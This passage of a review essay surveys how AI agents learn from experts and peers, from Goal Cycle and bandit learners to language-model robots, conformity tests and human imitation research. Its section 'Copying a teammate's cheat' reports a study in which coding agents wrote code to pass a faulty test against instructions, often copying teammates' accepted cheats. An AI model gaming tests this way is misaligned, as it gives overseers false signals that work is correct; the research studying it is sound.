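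Simple arithmetic shows why this could work. Suppose a fraction p of training episodes contain an anti-expert and the rest contain an expert. As before, following the expert earns 20 points and following the anti-expert all the way earns −18. A selective agent stops following after its first penalty, so it scores 1 − 1 = 0 with the anti-expert and still scores 20 with the expert.

| Share of anti-experts, p | Follows everyone | Gives up after a penalty | Advantage of being selective |
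|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 16.2 | 18 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 9 |

Even a few anti-experts make it worthwhile for an agent to choose whom to follow, but with too many, it may never learn to follow at all. If half of its partners are anti-experts, following everyone earns 1 point on average, no more than touching one goal and stopping. An agent has to discover that following raises its score before it can learn to follow selectively, so it might be better to introduce unreliable partners gradually. Cook and colleagues found a similar problem in their digit task, where agents never learned to use experts that acted too randomly.

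Neither Bhoopchand and colleagues nor Shah and colleagues report retraining the GoalCycle3D agent with unreliable partners, so the evidence for the remedy is indirect. Shah and colleagues found that more varied training prevented goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun, a platform game, and in a grid world where an agent collects apples while monsters chase it. The agent can also pick up shields that destroy the monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters nearby, so they learned to collect shields. In longer episodes they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, so they collected fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced periods without monsters, and they behaved as intended.

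These cases are easier than choosing a partner because the designers knew which situation was missing from training and could add it. Shah and colleagues warn that the main difficulty is anticipating every kind of variety that will matter. For example, an agent trained with experts and anti-experts might learn to judge a partner by its first two or three goals. Like the GoalCycle3D agent, it could then still follow a partner that started well and went wrong later.

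Having several partners present at once creates another problem, because the attention loss trains the network to locate the nearest player, who could be the anti-expert.

### A rule for judging other agents

A designer can also build the judgement into the learning algorithm. *Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning* (Mirzaei, Shariatpanahi and colleagues, 2026) does this for bandit problems. In these problems, an agent repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, and each arm gives a reward with its own unknown probability. The paper's social learner sees which arms the other agents choose, but not the rewards they receive. It doesn't know whether they are experts, beginners or agents with a different goal.

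The learner judges them by its own experience. It first works out a policy of its own, π_own, by a standard method called Thompson sampling, which chooses each arm with the probability that it is the best one, given the rewards so far. It then estimates the policy πᵢ of each other agent i from that agent's choices, giving more weight to recent ones. Finally, it looks for a policy π that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

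F(i, π) = c·D(π‖π_own) + H(π) + D(π‖πᵢ)

D measures how much two policies differ, H measures how random a policy is, and c sets how much the learner trusts its own experience. (The team calls F the free energy, by analogy with physics.) A good candidate is therefore decisive, similar to what agent i does, and compatible with what the learner has found out for itself. The solution is

π̃ᵢ(a) = π_own(a) πᵢ(a)^(1/c) / Zᵢ, where Zᵢ = Σₐ π_own(a) πᵢ(a)^(1/c)

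and its free energy is −c log Zᵢ. The learner uses the candidate from the agent with the highest Z. It also calculates a Z for itself, and if that is the highest, it ignores the others.

Suppose there are three arms, c is 0.5, and the learner's experience so far gives it the policy (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

| Agent | Its policy | Z |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly chooses arm 1 | (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.49 |
| The learner itself | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.24 |
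| Chooses at random | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.11 |
| Mostly chooses arm 3 | (0.05, 0.05, 0.9) | 0.08 |

The learner follows the agent that prefers arm 1, and the formula makes it choose that arm 99.8% of the time instead of 60%. The learner already had some evidence for arm 1, and the other agent's confidence makes the choice nearly certain. The agent that prefers arm 3 is equally confident, but the learner's own rewards are evidence against arm 3.

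At the start, the learner has no rewards to go by, and its own policy is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). Both confident agents then get a Z of 0.27, so the learner can't tell an expert from an agent that is reliably wrong. Mirzaei and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents their method from following an expert from the beginning.

They compared it with two earlier social methods, TUCB and OUCB, which are more optimistic about other agents, and with two standard methods for learning alone. Most of the tests used ten arms, of which the best gave a reward 90% of the time and the next best 70%. They ran each test about 500 times, with 2,000 choices per run, and measured how much reward each method lost compared with always choosing the best arm.

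When the only other agent was an opponent that always chose the worst arm, the learner soon did about as well as Thompson sampling alone, while TUCB did badly. In a larger group with three such opponents, two random agents and one useful agent, the learner picked out the useful one, while both earlier social methods did poorly. It also benefited from watching other beginners, even those using a weaker learning method. But when there was a perfect expert to copy, TUCB tended to do better unless the team adjusted the new method's settings.

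Mirzaei and colleagues also prove that if c is between 0 and 1, the learner eventually settles on the best arm, though other agents that choose badly can slow it down.

But a bandit problem is much simpler than Goal Cycle. Each choice gives its reward immediately, the odds never change, and the learner receives a clean record of who chose what. In Goal Cycle, a novice has to work all of this out from images, and a single choice may make sense only as part of a longer route. The team mentions promising early results on tasks with sequences of actions but gives no figures. It also tested only one social learner at a time, so the other agents never copied the learner or one another.

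The method also wastes some information. An opponent that always picks the worst arm shows the learner what to avoid, but the learner just stops following it. The researchers suggest using this information as an improvement, which would be the bandit version of working out the correct order from an anti-expert's mistakes.

The learner also needs some experience of its own before it can judge the experts. In a bandit problem, this means making a few poor choices. Getting that experience does much more harm where exploring alone is dangerous, which is also where a trustworthy expert would help most.

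## Do agents pretrained on human data also ignore experts?

Nearly all the agents described so far started with random weights, so they learned about other agents only through their own training. Agents built on language models learn to predict huge amounts of human writing before they start acting. They seldom ignore what another agent does, and some copy it readily, but copying does not reliably improve their results.

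### Prediction before any reward

A language model treats text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pretraining, it learns to predict each token xₜ from the ones before it, by minimising

L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Suppose a story contains the words "She took the key from the table, went to the door and". To give "unlocked" a high probability as the next word, the network must have learned something about keys and doors. It learns this without any reward, just as the prediction loss in Goal Cycle trained novices on events that brought them no reward. A pretrained agent may therefore already have learned things that novices trained only on reward never began to learn.

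This parallel is an interpretation that no experiment appears to have tested directly, and it has limits. In Goal Cycle, the predictions came from separate output layers, so a novice could predict an expert perfectly without following it. A language model acts by producing tokens, and it uses the same layers to act and to predict. *ICLR* (2026) describes a robot system that works this way, imitating a demonstration by predicting the next token. If the context (the model's input text and images) contains a record of an expert's moves, the most likely continuation may be the expert's next move. Predicting the expert then means copying it, which makes pretraining more like behavioural cloning than like an auxiliary loss.

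Human writing also explains what people do and why. A pretrained agent may have learned what keys are for before it observes an expert. That makes a demonstration easier to interpret but leaves less to learn from it.

Some imitation doesn't require knowledge of people. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Surprisingly Effective In-Context Robot Learners* (2026) uses a model pretrained on tables of data. The model receives a robot's past observations paired with the actions taken, and predicts the actions for a new observation. An agent that successfully copies a demonstration therefore gives only weak evidence that it understands the demonstrator.

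### Demonstrations placed in the context

The early results were disappointing. Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues (2024), in *LMAct*, gave leading models of the time up to 512 episodes of expert play in six tasks, including chess, tic-tac-toe and a simple grid world. In most cases the number of demonstrations made little difference. At chess, the models nearly always lost to a deliberately weakened program, however many expert games they had seen. Among the exceptions, two models reached the expert's level at tic-tac-toe with 256 episodes. Nearly all the models did well when the test episode was identical to the demonstration, so they could find and repeat an expert's moves. They had more trouble working out what to do in a new position.

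Models have improved a lot since then, but demonstrations still don't always help. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control a simulated two-armed robot without fine-tuning. The model chose where each hand should go, and ordinary software planned the movement. Without demonstrations, it fully succeeded in 22.5% of trials on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 tasks, and ranked above all 40 trained robot policies on the public leaderboard. The team then compared 340 matched pairs of runs. In each pair, one run included a demonstration of the same task in a different layout, and the other had no demonstration. Overall, the runs with a demonstration succeeded less often.

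*JustRUA* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with the same model and better control software, using 111 episodes covering all 42 tasks. The average score out of 100 was 38.0 without a demonstration, 39.9 with a visual one and 35.2 with a written one. The visual demonstration raised the score on memory tasks from 49.6 to 70.0 but lowered it on open-ended tasks from 48.1 to 36.6. Each group contains only a few tasks, so these changes may be partly due to chance.

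How the agent receives the demonstration may explain some of this. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot*, gave an agent one demonstration recorded in another scene, along with an index that let it look up short clips. The agent was again GPT-6 Astra, but this time it could call a trained policy to grasp objects. All versions had written notes from earlier attempts. On the longest tasks, the success rates were as follows:

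| What the agent received | New instructions | Objects in new places |
|---|---|---|
| Notes only | 85% | 72% |
| Notes and still images | 86% | 74% |
| Notes and the whole video | 84% | 66% |
| Notes, still images and searchable clips | 90% | 84% |

The notes-only figures come from another team's runs. In a better-matched test, both versions attempted the same 120 altered tasks from the same starting states. The agent solved 104 without the demonstration and 115 with it, and most of the gain came from the longest tasks.

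In one episode, the gripper closed on top of a coffee pot and failed to lift it. The agent looked up the clip of that grasp, saw the demonstrator take the pot by its handle, and did the same. In a sample of 100 such look-ups, 68 followed a failed step. The agent's instructions told it to consult a clip before a grasp and after a failure, so it didn't discover this habit for itself. The instructions and index directed the agent to what mattered, roughly as the attention loss did in GoalCycle3D.

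A little evidence also comes from physical robots. In *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents* (2026), GPT-6 Astra tried to pick up a towel and a notebook, three times each with a video of a person doing the task and three times each without. It succeeded twice at each task with the video and never without it. If the video made no difference, both successes on a task would fall in the video condition one time in five, and this would happen on both tasks one time in 25. The result is encouraging but rests on only 12 runs.

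Demonstrations seem to help most when the agent doesn't already know what to do, as the earlier work on the value of information would suggest. *Learning from Online Videos at Inference Time for Computer-Use Agents* (2025) turned online tutorials into step-by-step demonstrations with pictures. These demonstrations improved results by 10.2 points on tasks in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, but made little difference on Reddit, where the agent already knew how to post and comment. Transcripts alone didn't help.

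Some larger differences are weaker evidence about demonstrations. In *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (2026), an agent with one demonstration per task and a chance to rehearse succeeded 83.4% of the time. The best trained policy had 50 demonstrations per task and succeeded 61.7% of the time. But the systems also differed in their underlying models and in rehearsal, so the gap doesn't measure how much the demonstration contributed.

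Training can also teach an agent to use demonstrations. In *RoboTTT*, Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues (2026) trained a robot on human videos paired with robot recordings of the same task. Given one human video, the robot then assembled a new configuration in 6 of 10 trials, while the comparison systems always failed. The training objective directly rewarded reproducing the recorded actions, so the result doesn't show that imitation emerges from pretraining.

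### Copying a teammate's cheat

In these robot experiments, the designers gave the agent a demonstration and told it what the demonstration was for. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested what agents do when they merely see one another's work. The study included 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents across six commercial models, though most of the agents ran on one OpenAI model.

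Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a file containing their teammates' code, marked "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

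Vaid also arranged agents in networks of 256, where each could see the unlabelled work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on the second of the two problems used in the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so copying wasn't automatic.

These agents received no reward for copying and no auxiliary loss to make them notice their teammates. Most were still strongly influenced by a single example, which is nearly the opposite of what happened to reward-only novices in Goal Cycle. But they may have learned very little from the example. The study provides some evidence for each of two explanations for the copying.

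**Agents took the accepted cheat as permission to cheat.** Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the file also recorded that an audit had reversed the acceptance, although the code was the same. Some agents working alone saw no cheat, only a sentence stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of these 68 agents, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that had an empty file and no such sentence.

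**The cheat showed agents a method.** When lone agents saw a working cheat with no author or label, 12 out of 60 cheated, compared with 4 out of 60 without it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw these cheats still cheated.

The 30 agents that cheated after reading one sentence evidently already knew how to cheat. For agents like these, a teammate's example mainly changed which of their existing abilities they used. A novice learning from an expert in the key room would have to acquire an ability it lacked. Vaid's experiment also made copying unusually attractive, because no honest program could pass, whereas the agent that followed an anti-expert in GoalCycle3D lost points by doing so. Vaid used only programming tasks and didn't test whether agents would copy a better honest solution to a problem they couldn't solve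 alone.

The influence carried over to a new problem that started with an empty file. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Most of the effect therefore seems to have depended on the earlier conversation, much as a demonstrated route in GoalCycle3D was held in the agent's memory.

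One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied. It saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. All six models had been pretrained on human data, so pretraining alone doesn't determine how readily an agent copies. Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may partly explain the variation.

### Wrong peers and better ones

Studies of conformity give agents a question along with other agents' answers. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), one measure of conformity for Llama3-70B fell from 69.9% to 32.6% when the number of peers who agreed with one another fell from six to three. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) uses a harsher test, in which seven peers all give the same wrong answer. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's original experiments, people facing a unanimous wrong group conformed about 32% of the time. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) reports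 that peers mislead agents more easily than they correct them, which weakens the case for following peers. These tests measure whether an agent changes an answer, so they are only indirect evidence about whether it can learn a skill.

Agents may also fail to make full use of a better teammate. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, had teams of four models rank items by their usefulness after a shipwreck, and gave one member the coast guard's reasoning. The team's error was 59% higher than the expert's own even when everyone knew who the expert was, and about the same, 56% higher, when they didn't. The other members tended to propose compromises between the expert's ranking and their own. This also protected teams from a member told to sabotage them. These tests used small models from 2024, and later models are far more capable.

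The researchers' results with stronger models are less discouraging than the abstract suggests. The abstract reports losses of up to 41.1% "even when explicitly told who the expert is", but that figure comes from teams that didn't know who the expert was. It is also measured against an ideal team that gets a question right whenever any member can. When the researchers named an expert for each question, the teams beat their best single member on four of five benchmarks, scoring 36% against 29% on the hardest. The researchers chose the experts by checking who answered correctly, which gave the teams some help.

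*From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) is the closest test of learning from others for one's own benefit. It adapted the copying tournament of Rendell and colleagues, with ten agents choosing among 25 options for 100 rounds. Each agent earned only its own reward and could look at a peer's last choice and payoff before choosing. A simple algorithm earned more when it could look at peers, so their choices contained useful information.

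Three small language models gained little or nothing from seeing their peers. Total reward rose by 1.5% for one model and 4.0% for another, and fell by 20.7% for the third, GPT-OSS-20B. Reward per token fell by 30% to 52%. Bad copying doesn't explain GPT-OSS-20B's loss, since 93.2% of the options it copied were better than the best it had found alone. But its agents soon settled on a few options and stopped looking for others. Another model, Qwen3-14B, used so many tokens deciding whom to watch that it often ran out before choosing anything. Correcting these two problems didn't give the models a reliable advantage over solitary ones.

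Jha and colleagues then tried two larger models, which wrote and improved their own instructions for a task and could copy one another's. With peers, one model learned faster and the other used fewer tokens, but neither clearly did better for the same number of tokens. For one of the models, agents that looked at a peer once in each quarter of training finished 2.4 points ahead of agents that looked four times near the start, probably because their peers had more worth copying by then.

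The peers in these experiments were copies of the same model and began with the same knowledge, so no agent started with an expert beside it. A test closer to Goal Cycle would pair a pretrained agent with an expert whose skill it lacks, reward the agent only for its own results, and leave it to notice the expert on its own. Comparing the agent's results with and without the expert visible would show whether pretraining is enough or whether the agent also needs practice at learning from others. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) tries to provide such practice by fine-tuning language models in conversations with a teacher, but that teacher is trying to help.

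## Does learning from others need a built-in drive?

Reward alone did not make novices in Goal Cycle learn from experts, and language-model agents bring habits from human writing to every task. In both cases, something besides the task's reward made agents use what others were doing. Most of what the designers added was nothing like a drive such as hunger, so these cases don't show that learning from others needs a drive of its own.

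### Four things a designer can build in

A designer can help an agent learn from others by building in:

- a reward for a social act or outcome, such as copying, staying near others or winning approval
- an auxiliary loss that shapes the network's internal representation
- an architecture with memory
- a set of training experiences, which includes the tasks, the experts and how often the agent can see them

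All of these are built-in biases, but only the reward is strictly a drive, because it makes a social act valuable to the agent even when the act doesn't help with the task.

The difference matters most when following others is a mistake. Suppose an agent's only partner is the anti-expert from the five-goal example, and an episode lasts 1,800 steps. Copying the partner throughout earns −18 points, while touching one goal and then staying away earns 1. An attention loss adds nothing to either total, so staying away is still the better policy. But if the agent gets a bonus of b points for every step it spends copying, copying earns −18 + 1,800b. This is more than 1 once b is above about 0.011, and then even an agent that understood the situation perfectly would copy the anti-expert.

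The additions from the earlier experiments can be sorted as follows:

| What the designer builds in | Examples |
|---|---|
| Reward for a social act or outcome | The bonus for staying in sight of others in Multi-Agent Craftax |
| Loss that shapes the representation | Predicting or reconstructing the image, locating the expert, predicting another agent's actions |
| Architecture with memory | Recurrent layers |
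| Training experiences | Expert dropout, episodes alone, layouts that grow in stages, tasks that get harder as the agent improves, the exploration penalty, the colour that shows success |

The exploration penalty is part of the reward, but it isn't social, because an agent loses the same points for a wrong goal whether or not other agents are present. The penalty makes experts more useful, but it adds no reward for following them.

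The lower three rows list everything that got novices to learn from experts in Goal Cycle and GoalCycle3D. The table's only true drive kept agents together but reduced their achievements. However, the agents in that test were all learning from scratch and had no expert to stay near.

A training loss can also make an agent copy experts, as behavioural cloning shows, if it trains the policy itself and not only the layers that feed into the policy.

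### The argument for drives, premise by premise

The argument that learning from others needs a drive might go like this:

1. Agents trained on the task's reward alone ignored experts.
2. They learned from experts once designers added a bias.
3. Such biases are like drives.
4. What is true of these agents is true of other learners, including people.

The first premise is true of Goal Cycle and GoalCycle3D, but not in general. Novices in the hidden-goal rooms learned to follow an expert from reward alone, and Cook and colleagues trained their agents without any extra losses. A defender of the argument can fairly reply that these agents had other help, but a schedule of tasks and a memory layer are not drives. The rooms grew in stages, and the agents of Cook and colleagues had a newer kind of memory layer that does better than ordinary recurrent networks on memory tests. In the experiments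 on learning within an episode, those agents also received the number of the current attempt as an input, which could help them anticipate when the expert would be harder to see.

The second premise also needs qualifying. The prediction loss worked only with experts present, and the attention loss worked only with memory, though a bias can be necessary without being sufficient. The ablation in GoalCycle3D is good evidence that the attention loss was necessary there, with that algorithm and that body, but it can't show that every learner needs one.

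The third premise is more plausible than it seems from the definitions. Designers fix both losses and drives before learning starts, and either can produce an agent that follows others very persistently. The GoalCycle3D agent kept following an anti-expert through repeated penalties, much as it would have if following were itself rewarding.

But the agent's weights were fixed, so it could not unlearn a habit that had always been rewarded in training. Training it further with the anti-expert would be a good test, though nobody appears to have run it. If the agent has only a habit, the penalties should eventually remove it, because nothing in the reward supports it. If the agent has a drive with a large enough bonus, it should keep following the anti-expert indefinitely. The comparison is even weaker for the prediction loss, which applied to the walls and goals as much as to the experts.

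The fourth premise is the weakest. The explanation for why reward-only novices ignored experts applies to model-free learners, which are not trained to predict events that bring no reward. A learner that builds a model of its world makes such predictions whether or not other agents are involved. If brains also learn by predicting what they will sense next, as many neuroscientists think, people already have something like the prediction loss. They might need no further help to notice what experts do, or they might need help for reasons these experiments did not examine, such as difficulty working out which of their own muscles to move.

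A narrower claim still holds, which is that some model-free agents need a bias to start learning from experts in worlds where early mistakes bring large penalties. That bias doesn't have to be a drive, though a drive might work as well or better. To find out, researchers have to reward agents for something social and test the effect.

### Rewarding a novice for looking where the expert looks

Few experiments put an agent with a social reward beside an expert. *Joint Attention for Multi-Agent Coordination and Social Learning* (Lee, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) comes closest. The team rewarded agents for a simplified version of joint attention, which is psychologists' term for two people knowingly attending to the same thing, as when a child and a parent look at a toy together.

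Each agent's network had a visual attention layer, which gives every square of the map a weight. The weights add up to 1, so attending more to one square means attending less to the others. The agent's memory helps to set the weights, and the policy receives mostly information from the squares with high ones. At every step, the agents lost reward according to how much their attention maps differed, as measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

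JSD(A, B) = ½D(A‖M) + ½D(B‖M), where M = ½(A + B)

Here A and B are two agents' maps, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. On a map with only two squares, the divergence is 0 if both agents attend entirely to the same square. If the expert attends entirely to the first square and the novice divides its attention equally, it is about 0.22. If they attend entirely to different squares, it reaches its maximum of about 0.69.

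The team chose a reward over a loss because a loss would have pushed the maps together at every step, while an agent with a reward can look elsewhere for a while if this helps it earn more from the task later. The reward started at zero and increased during training because untrained agents attend more or less at random.

The test of learning from experts used a longer version of the key room from the first section. An agent had to take a key, open a door, collect a ball, open a box, put the ball down and go to a goal, in that order. Two novices trained beside one expert. Novices with the attention layer but no social reward learned faster with the expert than alone, and adding the joint-attention reward made them learn even faster.

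The first of these results suggests that a drive isn't necessary, since an architecture was enough. The second shows that a drive can help. There are reasons for caution, though. The agents saw the whole map, so a novice never had to keep the expert in view. The comparison was with novices learning alone, so it doesn't separate the benefits of watching the expert from the benefits of any changes the expert made to the world. The designers also had to read the expert's attention map from inside its network to calculate the reward, whereas a child can only guess what a parent is attending to from where the parent is looking.

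The same reward had a larger effect on cooperation. In a hunting game, an agent could collect berries worth 1 point or work with another agent to catch a stag, which earned each of them 5 points. Only the agents with the joint-attention reward learned to hunt stags.

### Rewarding influence and imitation

Other social rewards have been tested without experts. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for affecting what others did. An agent's reward at each step was

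r = αe + βc

where e is the task's reward, c is the agent's influence on the others, and α and β set how much each counts. To calculate c, the method compares how another agent is likely to act, given what this agent just did, with how it would act on average across everything this agent might have done:

c = Σⱼ D[p(aⱼ | a, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ)]

Here a is this agent's action, and aⱼ and sⱼ are the action and observation of agent j. Suppose this agent moves half the time and stands still the other half. Agent j goes left 90% of the time when this agent moves and 10% of the time when it stands still, so on average j goes left 50% of the time. Either action shifts j's probability of going left by 40 percentage points from that average, which gives this agent an influence of about 0.37. If j ignored this agent, the influence would be 0.

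The team used two games in which agents collect apples and do better as a group if they restrain themselves or share the work. In the first experiment, agents with the influence reward earned more in total than agents without it, over five runs of each kind. One agent with the reward had learned to move only when going for an apple and to stand still otherwise, so other agents could learn from its movements about apples they couldn't see.

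In the second experiment, agents could send one another symbols. In one of the games, agents did best when their messages were trained on influence alone, with no task reward. Across 100 training setups, agents that were more often influenced by messages also earned more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in one game and 0.34 in the other. Jaques and colleagues take this as evidence that the messages contained useful information. The correlation could also arise partly because agents in the better setups were better at everything, including responding to messages.

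In the third experiment, each agent had a second network that learned to predict the others' actions, and it used these predictions to estimate its own influence. Agents did better when the predictions served only as an auxiliary loss than with no addition, and better still when the predictions also produced an influence reward. So in these games, adding a drive improved results beyond what the corresponding loss achieved alone.

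But a drive to influence others suits a teacher better than a novice, because the agent benefits from being watched and gains nothing extra by watching someone more skilled.

In *Wanting to be Understood*, Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025) rewarded both sides of the exchange. Two agents with no task moved around a circle. Each received a buzz when it crossed the other agent, a stationary object, or a "shadow" that stayed a fixed distance from the other agent. Only crossing each other gave both agents a buzz. The team wanted to know whether a reward could make agents prefer interacting with each other without telling them when they had found each other.

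One version rewarded an agent for reproducing a pattern of buzzes it had just felt while standing still, and for having its own pattern repeated back to it. Agents rewarded only for behaving alike could have collected the full reward by both doing nothing, so the team counted only changes in the buzz. With this reward, the agents spent far more time crossing each other than anything else. A curiosity reward, which rewarded agents for finding that their confident predictions were wrong, produced no such preference, because the shadows and objects could surprise them too.

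In each episode of the next experiment, the team told only one agent which half of the circle its partner should be in, and only that agent earned points when the partner was there. Without social rewards, the partner had no reason to cooperate and didn't. With rewards for influencing and being influenced, the informed agent learned to guide its partner to the correct half. Removing the reward for being influenced made this harder, and Fernando and colleagues suggest that this reward is useful when one party is a teacher and the other a learner.

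This is perhaps the clearest case in which a drive was needed, because the partner got nothing from the task, whereas a novice in Goal Cycle earns points whenever it uses what the expert knows. The agents also learned to deal only with each other, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have followed a stranger's guidance.

### A caregiver who gives rewards

A child also learns from praise and disapproval, which can make an otherwise unrewarding action worth doing. *Value Internalization* models this with an agent on a 5-by-5 grid. The agent loses 0.045 points for every step forward, and a caregiver gives it 0.4 points for reaching a green square that has no value of its own.

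With the caregiver present, a trip of four steps earns 0.4 − 0.18 = 0.22 points. After the caregiver leaves, the same trip loses 0.18, so the agent does better by staying where it is. This is why its performance collapsed even though, at least at first, it could still reach the square.

The agent with an internal model of the caregiver's rewards has the total reward

U = R_e + P·R_s + (1 − P)·R_i

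R_e is the reward from the environment, R_s from the caregiver and R_i from the internal model. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise. This agent kept going to the square after the caregiver left. It could also keep learning from its internal rewards. After training with one obstacle, it used them to improve on grids with five, and did about as well as an agent that still received the real rewards. In another version, the caregiver rewarded the agent when a second player reached the square, but the agent first had to move a boulder that blocked that player's path. The agent internalised this reward too.

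The internal model can also reward the wrong behavior. When the researchers trained it on a twelfth of the data, the agent learned to collect more internal reward by moving in loops, and it reached the square less often.

The agent in these experiments already values the caregiver's rewards as much as any others, so the experiments can't show that it needs to value them to learn. The caregiver also gives no demonstration, since it never goes to the square. It gives the agent a goal, and the agent finds its own way there by trial and error.

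### Are people born to imitate?

The question of built-in drives is part of a long dispute among psychologists about how people come to imitate. A baby can see an adult's tongue but not its own, so it isn't obvious how the baby could know which movement would match. Nativists think people are born with at least some of this knowledge. Fernando and colleagues, for example, cite reports that babies only 45 minutes old try to copy an adult who sticks out their tongue.

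Cecilia Heyes disagrees. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), she argues that imitation is more like reading, a skill that people acquire from their culture. Adults copy babies' expressions, play clapping games with them and hold them up to mirrors. Each time, the baby sees a movement while making the same one, and ordinary associative learning connects the two. On this view, the inborn part is fairly small and includes extra attention to faces and voices, more interest in other people's company, and a powerful general ability to learn.

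Researchers dispute the evidence from newborns. Oostenbroek and colleagues (2016) tested 106 babies up to four times in their first nine weeks with eleven gestures and other displays. The babies were no more likely to make a gesture after seeing it than after seeing something else. Some of the researchers who had reported early imitation objected to how the tests were done, and argued that the data did show babies copying tongue protrusion. Even if they are right, copying one gesture is much narrower than a general ability to imitate.

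There is better evidence that newborns pay special attention to living things. In a study by Simion and colleagues (2008), two-day-old babies watched dots that traced the joints of a walking hen. They looked longer at these than at randomly moving dots, and longer when the hen was upright than when it was upside down. They had presumably never seen a hen, so they can't have learned this preference from hens.

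This looks like the biological counterpart of an attention loss. However, the attention loss changed what a network represented, while a baby that prefers to look at something is choosing an action. The preference might work through a small reward for looking at biological motion, which would make it a drive after all, but looking times can't show whether it does. Either way, the preference would lead the baby to look at living things, and the baby would still have to learn what to do with what it saw.

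Gergely Csibra and György Gergely propose another nativist theory, called natural pedagogy. In their account, babies are born ready to recognise when somebody is trying to teach them, from signals such as eye contact, a special tone of voice and well-timed responses. The babies then expect to learn something general, such as how a kind of object works rather than where this one is. This is an inborn expectation more than an inborn reward. It wouldn't help a novice in Goal Cycle, because the experts there never try to teach.

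The best human evidence for a built-in drive concerns contact with others. Fernando and colleagues point out that babies become very distressed if a caregiver's face suddenly goes blank, and that deaf children who grow up without a sign language invent one. Both suggest that people want interaction for its own sake. But babies may already have learned that a responsive face means food and comfort, and Fernando and colleagues acknowledge that the deaf children can see the people around them communicating.

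If people do have a drive to be with others, it may have evolved for reasons other than learning. In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025), simulated prey inherited the weights that determined what they found rewarding. In most runs, they evolved a positive reward for other prey. One lineage used it mainly to group for defence, while another relied more on escaping individually. Animals that stay together for safety also have more chances to learn from one another, so learning could be a side effect of the drive.

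The two sides disagree less about drives than about whether the ability to imitate is inborn. Heyes allows for an inborn interest in company, while natural pedagogy relies mostly on attention and expectations.

### How far simple copying rules can go

Heyes's view requires that small inborn biases can lead to something much richer. The 2026 simulations by Keßler and colleagues make this more plausible, because their learners never inferred what the expert wanted. One of the two copying rules gives a weight of ω to stepping towards the expert:

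π(a | s) = (1 − ω)π_own(a | s) + ω π_follow(a | s)

If ω is 0.6 and the learner has no preference among four directions, it takes the step towards the expert with probability 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 = 0.7. The other rule added a bonus κ to the value of whatever the expert did:

Q(s_expert, a_expert) ← Q(s_expert, a_expert) + κ

If all four actions start with the same value and the expert's action gets a bonus of 2, a learner using the usual softmax rule at a moderate temperature picks the expert's action about 71% of the time.

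Some learners also built an internal map of how likely each action was to lead from one square to another. After every real step, they used it to rehearse some imaginary ones. At the end of the simulation, the maps of learners that had used either social rule were more like the expert's than those of solitary learners, especially near the rewards. The social rules led learners to the places the expert visited, where they learned a similar map from their own experience, without being given any part of the expert's.

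In the last experiment, the team moved the starting positions when the expert left. The social learners with maps still did better than solitary learners with maps, so they had done more than memorise a route from one starting point.

It is debatable whether these rules are drives. The rule for following others acts directly on the learner's choices and doesn't change its rewards. The bonus is closer to a drive, but it changes the learner's estimate of an action's value, not the reward itself. Each time the learner tries the action, ordinary learning pulls the estimate back towards what the action really earns, so experience can eventually override the bonus. If copying itself were rewarded, the learner would be right to keep valuing the action.

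The designers built both rules into the simulations, so the results show what such a bias can do but not where it might come from. The team didn't include a learner that inferred the expert's goals, which might have done even better. It also never moved the walls, which would have tested the maps more severely, and it hasn't tested the predictions on people.

### Learning a skill and adopting a goal

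The caregiver's agent acquired a goal without a demonstration, whereas novices in Goal Cycle learned from experts how to get points, which they were rewarded for from the start. "Learning from others" can mean acquiring a goal or learning how to achieve one, and the case for a built-in drive is very different for each.

An agent can learn a skill from an expert without caring about the expert. In the driving simulator of Filos and colleagues, the learner benefited from drivers with different preferences by judging their behaviour according to its own preferences. People seem to do something similar. In an experiment in *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity* (2023), participants first worked out which gems each agent preferred. Later, when they were unsure of the way, they overwhelmingly chose to imitate the agent that wanted the same gems as they did. The instructions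 said that all the agents were equally capable, which should have stopped participants from choosing the one they thought most skilful. Participants kept their own goals and used what they knew about the agents' goals to decide whose route to copy.

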